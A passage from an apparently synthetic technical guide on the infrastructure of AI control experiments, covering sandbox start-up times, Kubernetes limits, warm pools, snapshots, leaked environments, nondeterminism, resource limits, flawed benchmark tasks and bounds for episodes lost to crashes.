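| Sandman pod with a large task image | Image download needed | 17.4 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
| Task directory without a container | 128 in parallel | 23–24 s (mean) | Yuan and colleagues |
| Task container | 128 in parallel | 89–91 s (mean) | Yuan and colleagues |

None of these rows includes the time needed to load months of orders into a database or to wait for six services to connect to each other. For the web shop, those stages could easily take longer than creating the pods.

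### When the environment is itself a cluster

The web shop's agent works inside pods and does not need to manage the cluster around them. Other realistic tasks require the agent to repair the cluster itself, for example by correcting a faulty Kubernetes configuration. Each episode of such a task needs its own cluster, because an agent with administrator rights over a shared cluster could stop every other episode on it.

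A small Kubernetes cluster can run inside a single sandbox. kind ("Kubernetes in Docker") runs each cluster node as a container, and k3s is a compact version of Kubernetes that also fits on one machine. Either way, a new control plane has to boot before it can accept pods. The application's pods then go through scheduling, address assignment, image loading and readiness checks. Like an inner container engine, the inner cluster starts without images unless the experimenter loads them beforehand.

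With a managed cluster, a cloud provider creates and operates the control plane, and the experimenter rents the machines. The networks, disks and machine failures are closer to those of a real company. But creating a new managed cluster for every episode requires provisioning new machines each time, which the other two arrangements avoid as long as the host has spare capacity.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, runs the same application on a small and a large cluster. The small one is a kind cluster with five simulated machines inside one virtual machine, which has 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Its images are preloaded, so it downloads nothing during a run. The large cluster is more realistic and consists of seven virtual machines with 76 processors and 152 GB of memory in total, almost five times as much of each. An eighth machine,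 not included in those totals, builds and stores the images.

Introducing a fault into a running cluster also takes time. Introducing or undoing some faults in *SRE-Marathon* requires replacing a service's image, which can take minutes. Runs with many such faults last longer than the planned 90 minutes. The benchmark therefore schedules faults by the agent's turns rather than by minutes, so that every agent still gets the same faults in the same order.

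*SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) presents 90 problems in live Kubernetes applications and argues against replacing the live system with recorded logs and measurements. Recordings would be much cheaper, but an agent could not test a hypothesis by changing something and watching the result. Two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, also use live systems. *SREGym* tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without background disturbances, and ran each problem three times in each setup, for a total of 2,160 runs. If every run needed a fresh deployment, and each deployment took a hypothetical five minutes, deployment alone would take 180 hours, or six hours with thirty runs in parallel. Those five minutes would add substantially to each run, since the agents' average repair time ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes.

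### How start-up time spreads over an episode

A slow start matters less the longer the agent works afterwards. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) measures this for four kinds of environment: single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed by Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. Its authors all work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

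The team ran fixed sequences of commands without a model, 100 times for each configuration. The lightest workload only launched a minimal command, while the heaviest downloaded a code repository, inspected it, applied a change and ran its tests. Cold start times differed by a factor of up to 110, with hosted sandboxes fastest and cloud virtual machines slowest. On the heaviest workload, cloud virtual machines took only about 1.9 times as long as hosted sandboxes, because the work itself took most of the time.

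Longer episodes narrow the relative gap in the same way. If start-up takes *F* seconds and each of *S* actions takes *a* seconds, the episode takes *F* + *S* × *a* seconds, or an average of *F*/*S* + *a* per action. Start-up's share of that average falls as *S* grows.

Two hypothetical environments each take 0.15 seconds per action, but one starts in 0.2 seconds and the other in 22 seconds, 110 times as long. With 10 actions, the episodes last 1.7 and 23.5 seconds, so the slower one takes about 14 times as long. With 150 actions, they last 22.7 and 44.5 seconds, and the slower one takes about twice as long. The gap is 21.8 seconds in both cases.

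Graviet and colleagues measured 23.4 seconds for a sequence of 150 actions in the fastest environment and 42.5 seconds in the slowest. Over a million episodes, the 19.1-second difference adds 5,316 hours of machine time. That matters to a company training a model, but a control experiment with 1,000 episodes would take only 5.3 hours longer, or about eleven minutes longer if thirty episodes ran at once.

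The measurements also leave out the time the model takes to choose each action. If it took five seconds per action, the two episodes would last about 773 and 793 seconds, a difference of 2.5%. The vendor's interest in the result is a reason for caution about the ranking, but a fixed delay spread over more actions adds less time to each one, regardless of who measured it.

Slow starts are a bigger problem while researchers are building a setting, because many of their test runs involve no model. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's reference solution passes its tests twice and that an empty solution fails them twice, using fresh pods. A control setting with 90 tasks would need 360 environments for the same check. If the shop took a hypothetical three minutes to start, that would add up to 18 hours of start-up time before the first real episode. Researchers often repeat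 such checks after changing an image or a scoring program.

### Why bursts fail before processors run out

When many environments start together, the control plane can limit how fast a cluster creates pods, even if plenty of processors are idle. Creating a pod that will spend most of its time waiting for a model takes the control plane about as much work as creating a busy one. Tests of single sandboxes do not reveal this problem.

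Every request goes to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives and records all changes. Before accepting a pod, the API server may call admission webhooks, programs that the cluster's operators add to check or modify requests. The scheduler then picks a machine, and the network software there assigns the pod an address. All jobs on a cluster share the API server and the webhooks, so a large experiment can prevent other teams from creating pods. This happened at Amazon when an evaluation sent requests with no rate limit. The engineers then slowed their requests and ran three copies of the webhook program instead of one.

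To compare sandbox managers, Yan and colleagues had sixteen client programs request 10,000 sandboxes at once. The 40 machines used for the pod-based managers had a total of 3,840 virtual processors, 15,360 GiB of memory and room for about 11,600 pods. The sandboxes needed 2,500 processors and 10,000 GiB.

Sandman made half of the 10,000 sandboxes usable in 116 seconds and all of them in 308. Agent Sandbox in its default configuration delivered only 1,124. The control plane limited its requests, the client software returned errors, and 2,570 sandboxes were still present when the clients exited. Retrying failed requests raised the number to 6,459. When the engineers also limited the rate of requests, Agent Sandbox delivered all 10,000 in 576 seconds. Limiting the rate helped because a refused request that is retried immediately adds to the load that caused the refusal.

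This comparison is better evidence for limiting the request rate than for Sandman's superiority. The engineers tuned their own system more than the others and ran most configurations only once. In repeated tests without network rules, Sandman took 237–282 seconds to deliver all 10,000 sandboxes, which overlaps with Agent Sandbox's range of 259–301 seconds. Earlier versions of Sandman also failed under load. One delivered only 4,087 sandboxes when sixteen clients each sent up to 12.5 requests per second.

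Network addresses can run short in a similar way. On Amazon's cluster, each machine keeps a small stock of addresses ready for new pods and has to request more when the stock runs out. In one test, the engineers created 1,000 pods at ten per second. When they spread the pods evenly, no machine received more than three, and every pod got an address at the first attempt. With the cluster's default placement, one machine received 65 pods, and 254 pods failed to get an address at first. All the pods eventually started, but the slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds, compared with 8 seconds when the pods were spread evenly. The team ran each arrangement once, so changes in the cluster between runs may explain part of the difference.

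Spreading pods across more machines means that more machines need a copy of the image. In the same test, 263 machines had to download it under even placement and none did under default placement, though the image was small. Reflection prefers to send sandboxes with the same image to the same machines, so that fewer machines have to download it. For the web shop, downloading the images to every machine in advance would allow even placement without downloads when sandboxes start.

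According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection divided its sandboxes among more than twenty clusters, partly because a single Kubernetes control plane could not create them fast enough. A gateway sends repeated attempts at the same task to the same cluster where possible, because that cluster may still have the image, and uses another cluster when the preferred one is full. Each cluster does the final check that it has room.

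DeepSeek divides its machines into separate groups for the same reason. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, explains that the information used to place sandboxes can be slightly out of date as long as every machine checks its own limits before accepting one, so the central software doesn't need to keep an exact count of everything. Huang and colleagues report that one group of nearly 160 machines can create more than 5,000 sandboxes per second. A single training or evaluation job may request up to 32,000.

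Few control experiments come near these numbers, but those with multi-service environments come closer. Thirty parallel copies of the web shop need only 180 pods. Twelve experiments started at once, with 100 parallel episodes each, would request 7,200. At a hypothetical limit of twenty pods per second, the last shop would start after six minutes, a small delay for an experiment that lasts several hours. Rate limits are therefore a worthwhile precaution, but they have to cover all the experiments on a cluster together, since twelve separate limits of twenty would allow 240 requests per second.

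Renting sandboxes doesn't remove such limits. Amazon's team first used the company's own managed service, which by default allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions and 30 calls per second to start, stop or use them. The team obtained higher limits for some of these calls, but when many sessions ended together, stop calls reached about 117 per second and episodes timed out. A research group that rents sandboxes would do well to check the limits on creation and deletion before planning a large batch.

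### Warm pools

A warm pool is a set of environments started in advance and kept idle until an episode needs one. The software then checks that an environment from the pool still works, assigns it to the episode and starts a replacement. The agent can begin almost immediately, but the idle environments occupy memory and processors while they wait.

Yan and colleagues measured this trade-off in three pairs of training runs. They used the pool only for grading, in which a separate sandbox tests the agent's finished code. The pool cut the time to obtain a grading sandbox from about 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, and ready pods served 93–96% of requests. But the processor-hours reserved for all sandboxes rose to 2.46 times the total without a pool, mostly because of pods that sat idle for up to 35 minutes.

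The shorter wait had no clear effect on training speed. After the first step, training steps were on average 8.7 seconds shorter with the pool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Much of the grading overlapped with other work, so a shorter wait did not necessarily shorten the whole run.

Removing idle environments sooner can make a pool less wasteful. When the engineers replayed their records with a limit of five minutes, ready pods still served about 95–98% of requests, with roughly half the idle time. Making the pool too small is worse than having none. In another experiment, the engineers allowed only 32 pods and replaced them slowly, and half of the gradings waited for a new pod, typically for 38.6 seconds. The median wait across all gradings was 7.8 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds in the runs that created every sandbox on demand.

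The number of environments the pool needs is roughly the rate at which episodes begin multiplied by the time a replacement takes to start. If a new episode began every ten seconds and the web shop took three minutes to start (both hypothetical), the pool would need about 18 shops, or 108 containers, and more to absorb a sudden burst of episodes. Each environment in the pool also fits only the tasks that use its images. The experimenter could get around this by keeping healthy shops in the pool and inserting each task's fault when its episode begins.

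Preparing environments only partly is cheaper. Graviet and colleagues propose keeping them at several stages of readiness, for example with only the image loaded or with the code and its dependencies in place. Storing an image on disk costs far less than keeping a shop running. Partial preparation may be enough for a planned batch of control episodes, because the experimenter knows which environments come next and can start one while another episode is still running. A pool of running shops is more useful when researchers develop a task interactively and would otherwise wait several minutes after each change.

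### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved state that can be restored later. A disk snapshot contains the files, so the shop's database can start with its orders already loaded, but the services still have to boot. Restoring a snapshot that also includes memory and running processes returns the shop to the moment after its readiness checks, skipping both the data loading and the boot.

Snapshots are especially valuable for microVMs. A running Linux process can quickly create a near-copy of itself because the two share memory until one changes it. *Aquifer* (2026), a study of how to store microVM snapshots, explains that a whole virtual machine cannot be copied this way. Each new microVM needs its own virtual processors, disks and network card, along with records in the host's kernel that two machines cannot share. Restoring a snapshot has therefore become the main way to avoid cold starts for microVMs.

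A snapshot has to be copied to a machine before it can be restored there. *Readie* (2026), a system for running short scripts written by agents, keeps many snapshots of a few tens of megabytes, each with a different selection of software packages. For each script, it looks for the smallest snapshot that contains most of what the script needs. A single snapshot with every popular package would cover more scripts but load too slowly. The web shop's snapshot cannot be divided this way, because every episode needs all six services and their data, and the saved memory alone might take up several gigabytes. It therefore makes sense to keep a copy of the snapshot on each machine's disk.

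In tests by Yan and colleagues, CubeSandbox, an open-source manager from Tencent Cloud, restored a small microVM in 0.08 seconds. The machine was not always ready by then, and 123 of 603 first commands had to be repeated, but they all succeeded within 0.33 seconds of the machine's creation.

In a burst of 10,000 requests, CubeSandbox delivered 7,740 usable sandboxes, or 8,860 when clients retried the first command for up to ten seconds. Amazon's engineers ran CubeSandbox with nested virtualization and had switched off its internal readiness check, which failed on their installation. They say their setup may not have been optimal, so these results are weak evidence of what an experienced operator could achieve.

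Restoring a multi-service system is harder than restoring a single small sandbox. If the six services run in separate pods, the experimenter has to save all six states at the same moment, or the queue may contain a confirmation email for an order that the database has not yet recorded. Putting all six in one microVM avoids this, because a single snapshot captures everything. The restored copies also start with the same memory, including dead connections, an outdated clock and possibly the same random number generator state. The setup script has to correct these before the agent starts.

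Researchers can also take snapshots during an episode, to recover from an interruption or to continue from the same point several times. *DeltaBox* (2026) aims to save and restore both files and processes within milliseconds for these purposes. One snapshot taken before the agent's first command is enough to give each episode a fresh start.

### Why reverting files is not a reset

Undoing the agent's changes after an episode, while the shop keeps running, can miss some of them. In a programming task, the version-control program Git can restore the original source code and delete new files faster than a new container can start, but it only covers the project's own directory. The agent may have installed a package elsewhere, changed a setting in its home directory or left a program running in the background. In the web shop, it has probably also placed test orders, added jobs to the queue and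 filled the cache with pages from the modified version.

To test how much this matters for grading, Yan and colleagues deliberately left traces of earlier work in sandboxes and then graded 787 solutions with each method. When they only reverted the project with Git, 64 of the results were wrong. Their own method records the state of packages, system files, processes and other settings when the sandbox starts, and compares that record with the current state after each use. If the software cannot restore the original state, it deletes the sandbox. This method produced no wrong results in the test.

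The check typically took between a quarter and half a second. On one collection of tasks, it required a fresh sandbox in only 8 of 64,199 cases, but on another it did so in 23.7% of cases, mostly because tests had rebuilt files or changed package records. By default, the check ignores shared memory and some deeply nested files, so it can miss changes. Reuse reduced the number of new sandboxes per grading by only 29% compared with a pool of single-use sandboxes, and the reused ones also sat idle between gradings.

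These sandboxes only ran tests on finished code. The web shop's agent has administrator rights and may work in the shop for hours, so a complete list of what to check would have to cover six services and their data. If the list missed something, one episode could influence the next, and the experimenter would wrongly count them as independent runs. Deleting the shop and starting another copy, from images or a snapshot, is slower but much easier to trust.

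### Environments nobody is waiting for

Deleting a sandbox is simple as long as the program that requested it is still keeping track of it. Suppose the experiment software requests a sandbox and gives up after two minutes because a download is slow. The control plane has already recorded the request, and the machine continues the download. The sandbox becomes ready a minute later, after the software has requested another one. Nothing will use the first sandbox, but it still takes up memory and a network address.

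Thousands of leftover pods accumulated in a stress test of Sandman. At the peak, there were at least 4,181 more running pods than places for agents, and 5,904 pods remained until Kubernetes cleaned up at the end. Yan and colleagues traced the problem to three situations: the requesting program stops waiting, the API server reports an error after recording the pod, or a request to delete the pod gets lost.

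Sandman now keeps managing a sandbox after the program that requested it has given up. If the sandbox becomes ready late, Sandman deletes it or moves it to the warm pool. Every request carries a unique identifier, and after an error Sandman looks for the pod and deletes it only if the identifier matches, because two programs might choose the same name. In a simulated test of such a name clash, a design that deleted the pod after any error removed another program's pod in all 40 trials. Sandman also repeats each deletion until the control plane confirms it. As a last resort, Kubernetes removes the sandboxes when the main program's own pod disappears. This removal took about eleven seconds in one check.

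The engineers also cancelled requests at random in all four managers. Sandman and Agent Sandbox left nothing behind. OpenSandbox left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests, and CubeSandbox left one running for each of its 19. The OpenSandbox result would look better in ordinary use, because the test let each sandbox run for up to four hours, while the default is ten minutes.

A maximum lifetime is a useful safeguard because it works even if every other program has crashed. DeepSeek's platform can also stop a sandbox that has been idle for a set time. In a control experiment, a ten-minute lifetime would end most long episodes early, and an agent waiting for a slow reply from its model may look idle. The experimenter has to set the lifetime above the longest legitimate episode and the idle limit above the longest legitimate pause, so abandoned shops will keep running until they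 reach one of those limits.

The simplest additional check for a small group is to compare the number of running shops with the number of active episodes every few minutes. Thirty abandoned shops would take up 180 containers, and a cluster with room for only 180 could not start the next batch of thirty. Sandman does not regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, and its engineers acknowledge that it would miss leaks whose causes they have not yet found.

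## Nondeterminism and infrastructure failures

Two episodes that start from identical copies of the web shop rarely end the same way. Part of the difference comes from the agent, whose behaviour the researchers want to measure, and part from the machines, networks and programs around it. Some episodes also crash before anyone can score them.

Random variation between episodes averages out. Suppose the true rate of unsafe episodes is 10%. An estimate from 1,000 independent episodes will typically be off by about one percentage point, and an estimate from 10,000 by about 0.3 points. A systematic error pushes the estimate in one direction, and more episodes do not reduce it. If a tight memory limit ends 2% of all episodes shortly before an unsafe action, and the experimenter counts those episodes as safe, the estimate will settle near 8% instead of 10%.

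The same source can produce either kind of error. A slow network adds variation if it affects episodes at random. But if the experimenter tests one set of safeguards on a quiet night and another on a busy afternoon, the slow network contributes to the apparent difference between them.

### The model's output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software running it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed (the starting value of the random number generator) makes the software draw the same random numbers each time. Neither setting guarantees the same output twice, because the probabilities can change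 slightly between runs.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt because of rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order varies because a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the fastest order depends on the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

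The lab requested 1,000 answers to the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0, and received 80 different texts. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculation routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the normal routines took 26 seconds and the new ones took 55, which the lab reduced to 42 by improving one of them.

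According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), developers of serving software have begun to adopt batch-independent routines, but the type and number of graphics processors can also change a model's output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random picks, while these routines control only the numerics. A group that runs its own model can control both and keep the hardware constant. A customer of a commercial model provider usually controls neither the hardware nor the load.

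Small differences matter more for agents than for models giving a single answer, because each command changes what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass on its commands) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 episodes in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

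The variation persisted at temperature 0, where one combination solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. In one pair of episodes, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before differing in the wording of a single sentence. One agent then searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Setting the temperature to 0 to get steadier results can also weaken the agent being tested. One of the models solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

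Researchers run control experiments partly to estimate the randomness in the agent's choices, so it makes sense to hold the environment as constant as possible and let the agent vary as it would in deployment. If both the agent and the shop were deterministic, a thousand repetitions of a task would carry no more information than one. Fixed seeds are more useful for debugging, when a researcher wants to reproduce an episode that went wrong.

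### Services, clocks, packages and images

A race condition is a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose the agent restarts the API while the queue is sending it a job. If the API comes back in time, the job succeeds. Otherwise the agent sees an error that another agent running the same commands would not see. Readiness checks prevent many races at startup, and a scorer that waits for the queue to empty is more reliable than one that waits ten seconds. Races can still occur during the agent's work because the operating system decides which process runs next. A real shop has them too, so removing them all would make the setting less realistic.

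Clocks cause a more predictable problem. If the discount code expires at the end of the month, the agent's task becomes impossible the next day. An experimenter can avoid this by starting every episode at the same simulated date. An ordinary container uses its host's clock, so this requires either a virtual machine or software that intercepts requests for the time. The clock still advances during the episode, and a false date can make programs reject the security certificates of outside services.

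Many commands also print timestamps and process IDs, which become part of the model's input and can change its next command even when the model is deterministic. A few similar details are easy to hold constant. For example, Python iterates over some collections in an order that depends on a random seed, which the experimenter can set.

Software packages change while an experiment is running. If the agent installs a library without specifying a version, it normally gets the newest one, so a release halfway through the experiment gives later episodes a different task. Exact version numbers and the frozen package mirrors described earlier prevent this for every package the mirrors hold. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026), a system for training coding agents, also puts the packages needed for grading into the task's image, so that a network fault cannot change a grade. Its setup stops at the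 first error, so that a failed installation doesn't look like a mistake by the agent.

A tag, such as "version 2", is a label that an image's publisher can move to a different image. A digest is computed from an image's contents, so it always refers to the same files. Yan and colleagues used digests in all their training runs and experiments. However, an image with a digest can still become unavailable. In some of their earlier work, a base image expired from the registry, and engineers had to rebuild it before new sandboxes could start. Rebuilding from the same instructions may download newer packages and produce a different image, so anyone who wants to repeat an experiment later should keep copies of the finished images.

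### Resource limits

Memory and processor limits affect both how many episodes crash and how many tasks the agent can solve. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of pod errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

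Terminal-Bench specifies an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, so a brief spike in memory use could end an episode. The leaderboard's sandbox provider was more lenient. To measure the effect of enforcement, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

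Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement of resource limits to 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% without a limit. Anthropic found no change in the success rate beyond noise between strict enforcement and three times the specification, mostly because the agents in the crashed episodes had not been heading for a correct solution. Removing the limit then reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, to 6 points above its level under strict enforcement.

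Above about three times the specification, then, the extra resources made the test easier. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, and only agents that implement the mathematics themselves can succeed. Either limit is legitimate, but the choice affects which agents pass.

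Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Agents with five times the baseline memory scored 1.54 points higher across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, one that the container is guaranteed and a higher one at which the system kills it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Setting the higher level at three times the specification met that test on Terminal-Bench. A control experiment would need its own calibration, because Anthropic measured successful work but not unsafe actions, and an agent with more memory may have more opportunities for both. The web shop also has six limits to set, and a database that runs out of memory can stop the other five services from working.

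### Load from other episodes

Allowing containers to exceed their guaranteed resources makes each episode depend on the others running on the same machine. If thirty agents start builds at once, they may need more memory than the machine has, even if any one of them could build alone without trouble. Competition for the processor and disk also slows commands. A build that takes four minutes on a quiet machine might take six on a busy one and exceed a five-minute limit.

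*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. The study also graded the state that agents left at timeout, and 11.8% of those graded timeouts passed. Some agents had therefore solved the task but kept working until time ran out.

The load may also be on the model provider's side. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model answered more slowly when demand was high, but it did not formally measure the effect. The company suggests running an evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

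Reserving processors and memory for each shop reduces the interference, as does running fewer shops at once. The experimenter can also limit the number of commands the agent runs instead of its minutes. Du and colleagues set separate time limits for separate stages, so a slow setup does not use up the agent's time. Disks, networks and remote models will still vary in speed. Running the episodes of all conditions in random order over the same period makes this variation a source of random error rather than a systematic advantage for one set of safeguards.

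### Tasks that give the wrong verdict

Some tasks produce wrong results even when every machine works properly. Yan and colleagues looked for such tasks by grading the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, which are fixes written by the projects' own developers. They graded each solution at least twice under each of sixteen combinations of eight settings, including processor and memory limits, network access, the user account, the hash seed and the time zone. No agent took part, so any change in the verdict came from the environment or the tests.

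The verdict was stable for 481 tasks. It depended on the conditions for 15 others, of which 11 changed when the engineers blocked outgoing traffic and four changed with processor settings. Two more tasks gave inconsistent results under identical conditions, and two failed consistently because of problems with their images. In a larger collection of 2,401 tasks, 115 solutions (4.79%) depended on the conditions. Twenty-two tasks in that collection ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

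Control experiments normally block internet access, so an agent that correctly fixed the bug in one of the 11 network-dependent tasks would still fail every episode. Repeating the task would only make the wrong result look more certain. The two inconsistent tasks distort an average less because their errors at least partly cancel out.

A sandbox's actual settings may also differ from the ones the experimenter configured. Sandman can check the settings from inside each sandbox, and in 116 of 7,514 stored readings the memory limit was 16 GiB when it had been configured as 8 GiB, or the reverse.

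Amazon's team used 0.06 to 0.14 pod-hours per task to check that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails. At that rate, checking the 906 ordinary tasks of *LinuxArena* would take 54 to 127 pod-hours, although multi-service environments need more pods and start more slowly. The check is worth the compute because it can catch faulty tests. For two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the official tests accepted a solution that changed nothing.

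A task can pass this check and still be unfair, because its tests may accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%).

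Most of the problems were of four types. Some tests required implementation details that weren't in the instructions, and others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others were misleading. The engineers found tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agent review found.

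OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the working tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score. At least ten points must then come from broken tasks, so the flaws cannot only have lowered scores.

A control setting has two scorers to validate, one for the work and one for safety. The reference solution tests the work scorer. To test the safety scorer, the experimenter needs at least one prepared episode with a known safety failure and one with only legitimate work. A safety scorer that is too strict may count a harmless change to the shop's configuration as a failure, while one that covers too little will miss real failures and understate the failure rate.

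### Errors that look like results

Infrastructure failures are hardest to find when the episode finishes normally. Yan and colleagues discovered that an earlier version of the program that runs commands in their sandboxes could report a failed command as successful. When they reproduced the fault under controlled conditions, the program misreported the failure in all 200 trials. The team's production runs had used that version, and how often the fault occurred in them cannot be determined from the records.

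An editing tool had a similar flaw. It read only the first 2,000 lines of a file and then saved what it had read. In a test, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines. In another case, no one had set a time limit, so the grading software stopped long test runs after 300 seconds and correct solutions failed.

If the first fault occurred in the web shop, the agent might read that its build had succeeded, report the discount bug as fixed, and leave the old version running. The agent would look careless or dishonest to a scorer. The logs would show no crash, and running more episodes would produce more of the same wrong results. One precaution is to run a fixed script of commands in the shop before each batch and compare every reply and the final state with known correct results.

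### Failed runs as missing data

When an episode crashes, the experimenter often cannot tell whether it would have become unsafe, so counting it as safe would be wrong. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents with tools fail, explicitly does not treat unscored episodes as refusals or as cases where the agent rightly did nothing. A crashed episode's result is missing, and the experimenter can calculate how much it could change the experiment's overall result.

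Let *m* be the share of episodes lost and *r* the rate of unsafe episodes among the rest. The rate over all episodes lies between (1 − *m*) × *r*, if none of the lost episodes would have been unsafe, and (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m*, if all of them would have been. With 5.8% of episodes lost and a rate of 10% among the rest, the overall rate is between 9.4% and 15.2%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this kind of analysis to the economist Charles Manski and notes that the width of the range always equals the share of missing outcomes. This uncertainty is in addition to sampling error, and a larger experiment that loses the same share of episodes does not reduce it.

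The table applies the calculation to loss rates from two studies of Terminal-Bench. The 10% rate is hypothetical throughout.

| Where the loss rate comes from | Episodes lost | Possible rate over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no resource limit | 0.5% | 9.95–10.45% |
| Anthropic, three times the specified resources | 2.1% | 9.8–11.9% |
| Anthropic, strict limit | 5.8% | 9.4–15.2% |
| *Benchmarks as Software*, all infrastructure errors | about 27% | 7.3–34.3% |

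Lost episodes matter more when unsafe outcomes are rarer. If only 1% of the scored episodes are unsafe and 5.8% of all episodes are lost, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 6.7%, which is more than six times the observed rate. Lost episodes also make comparisons less certain. If two sets of safeguards each show a rate of 10% and each lose 5.8% of their episodes, their true rates could differ by up to 5.8 points in either direction.

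Many researchers drop the lost episodes, which assumes they would have turned out like the others. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against that assumption, since most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Suppose 500 of 1,000 episodes succeed and 58 of the rest crash, all of which would have failed. Dropping the 58 raises the success rate from 50% to 53.1%. Nobody seems to have measured whether unsafe episodes crash more or less often than safe ones, and the answer may well depend on the setting.

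Assuming the worst about every lost episode can produce ranges that are too conservative. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered such worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they often had this problem. Recording why each result is missing can narrow these ranges. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where people's test results were missing for several reasons, and obtains narrower ranges than an analysis that treats all missing results alike.

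Suppose that 58 of 1,000 web shop episodes fail, 38 of them because a machine broke down before the agent's first command. The experimenter can repeat those 38. If the rate among scored episodes stays at 10%, the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9.8% to 11.8%, depending on how the 20 episodes still missing would have been scored.

Partial records can narrow the range further. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, so its log of the agent's commands survives when the shop crashes. If the log already shows a safety failure, the episode counts as unsafe whatever would have happened next, so only episodes that were safe up to the crash remain uncertain.

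### When to run an episode again

Repeating an episode is safe when the failure could not have depended on anything the agent did. The clearest case is a failure before the agent's first command. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage infrastructure, repeats an attempt if the environment fails to start, but scores whatever happens once the agent can act. An agent that disables a network connection fails the checks that need it, so it cannot get another attempt by breaking its environment.

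The repetition should use the same task, because replacing tasks that are slow to start would gradually change the mix.

A crash in the middle of an episode is harder to judge, even when the agent clearly did not cause it, because longer episodes are more likely to be interrupted by machine failures. Suppose half of all episodes are short and 2% of these are unsafe, while the other half are long and 18% of these are unsafe, so the overall rate is 10%. If machine failures end a quarter of the long episodes and the experimenter drops them, the estimate falls to 8.9%. Rerunning the interrupted episodes corrects the error if the task determines the length, because each long task eventually produces a long episode. If the length depends on the agent's choices, the rerun may be short, and the estimate stays too low.

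For the same reason, repeating episodes until one finishes cleanly can be misleading. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, excludes attempts that time out or fail and repeats them until one runs without interruption. The resulting score measures how good the agent's work is when it finishes, but not how often it finishes. In a control experiment, the score would also leave out any unsafe action in the discarded attempts.

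*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, gives a fuller account. It reports 768 scored runs across eight agents and lists the others: 215 ended because the connection to the model kept failing, 108 because of cancellations, 18 because of runtime errors in the infrastructure, and a few smaller groups for other reasons. The researchers continued or replaced the interrupted runs. They counted running out of memory or time as the agent's failure, and they didn't use the scores to decide which runs to include. Using the scores could bias the results, because a researcher who investigates only surprising results will find infrastructure faults mostly in those runs, and repeating them pulls the estimate towards what the researcher expected.

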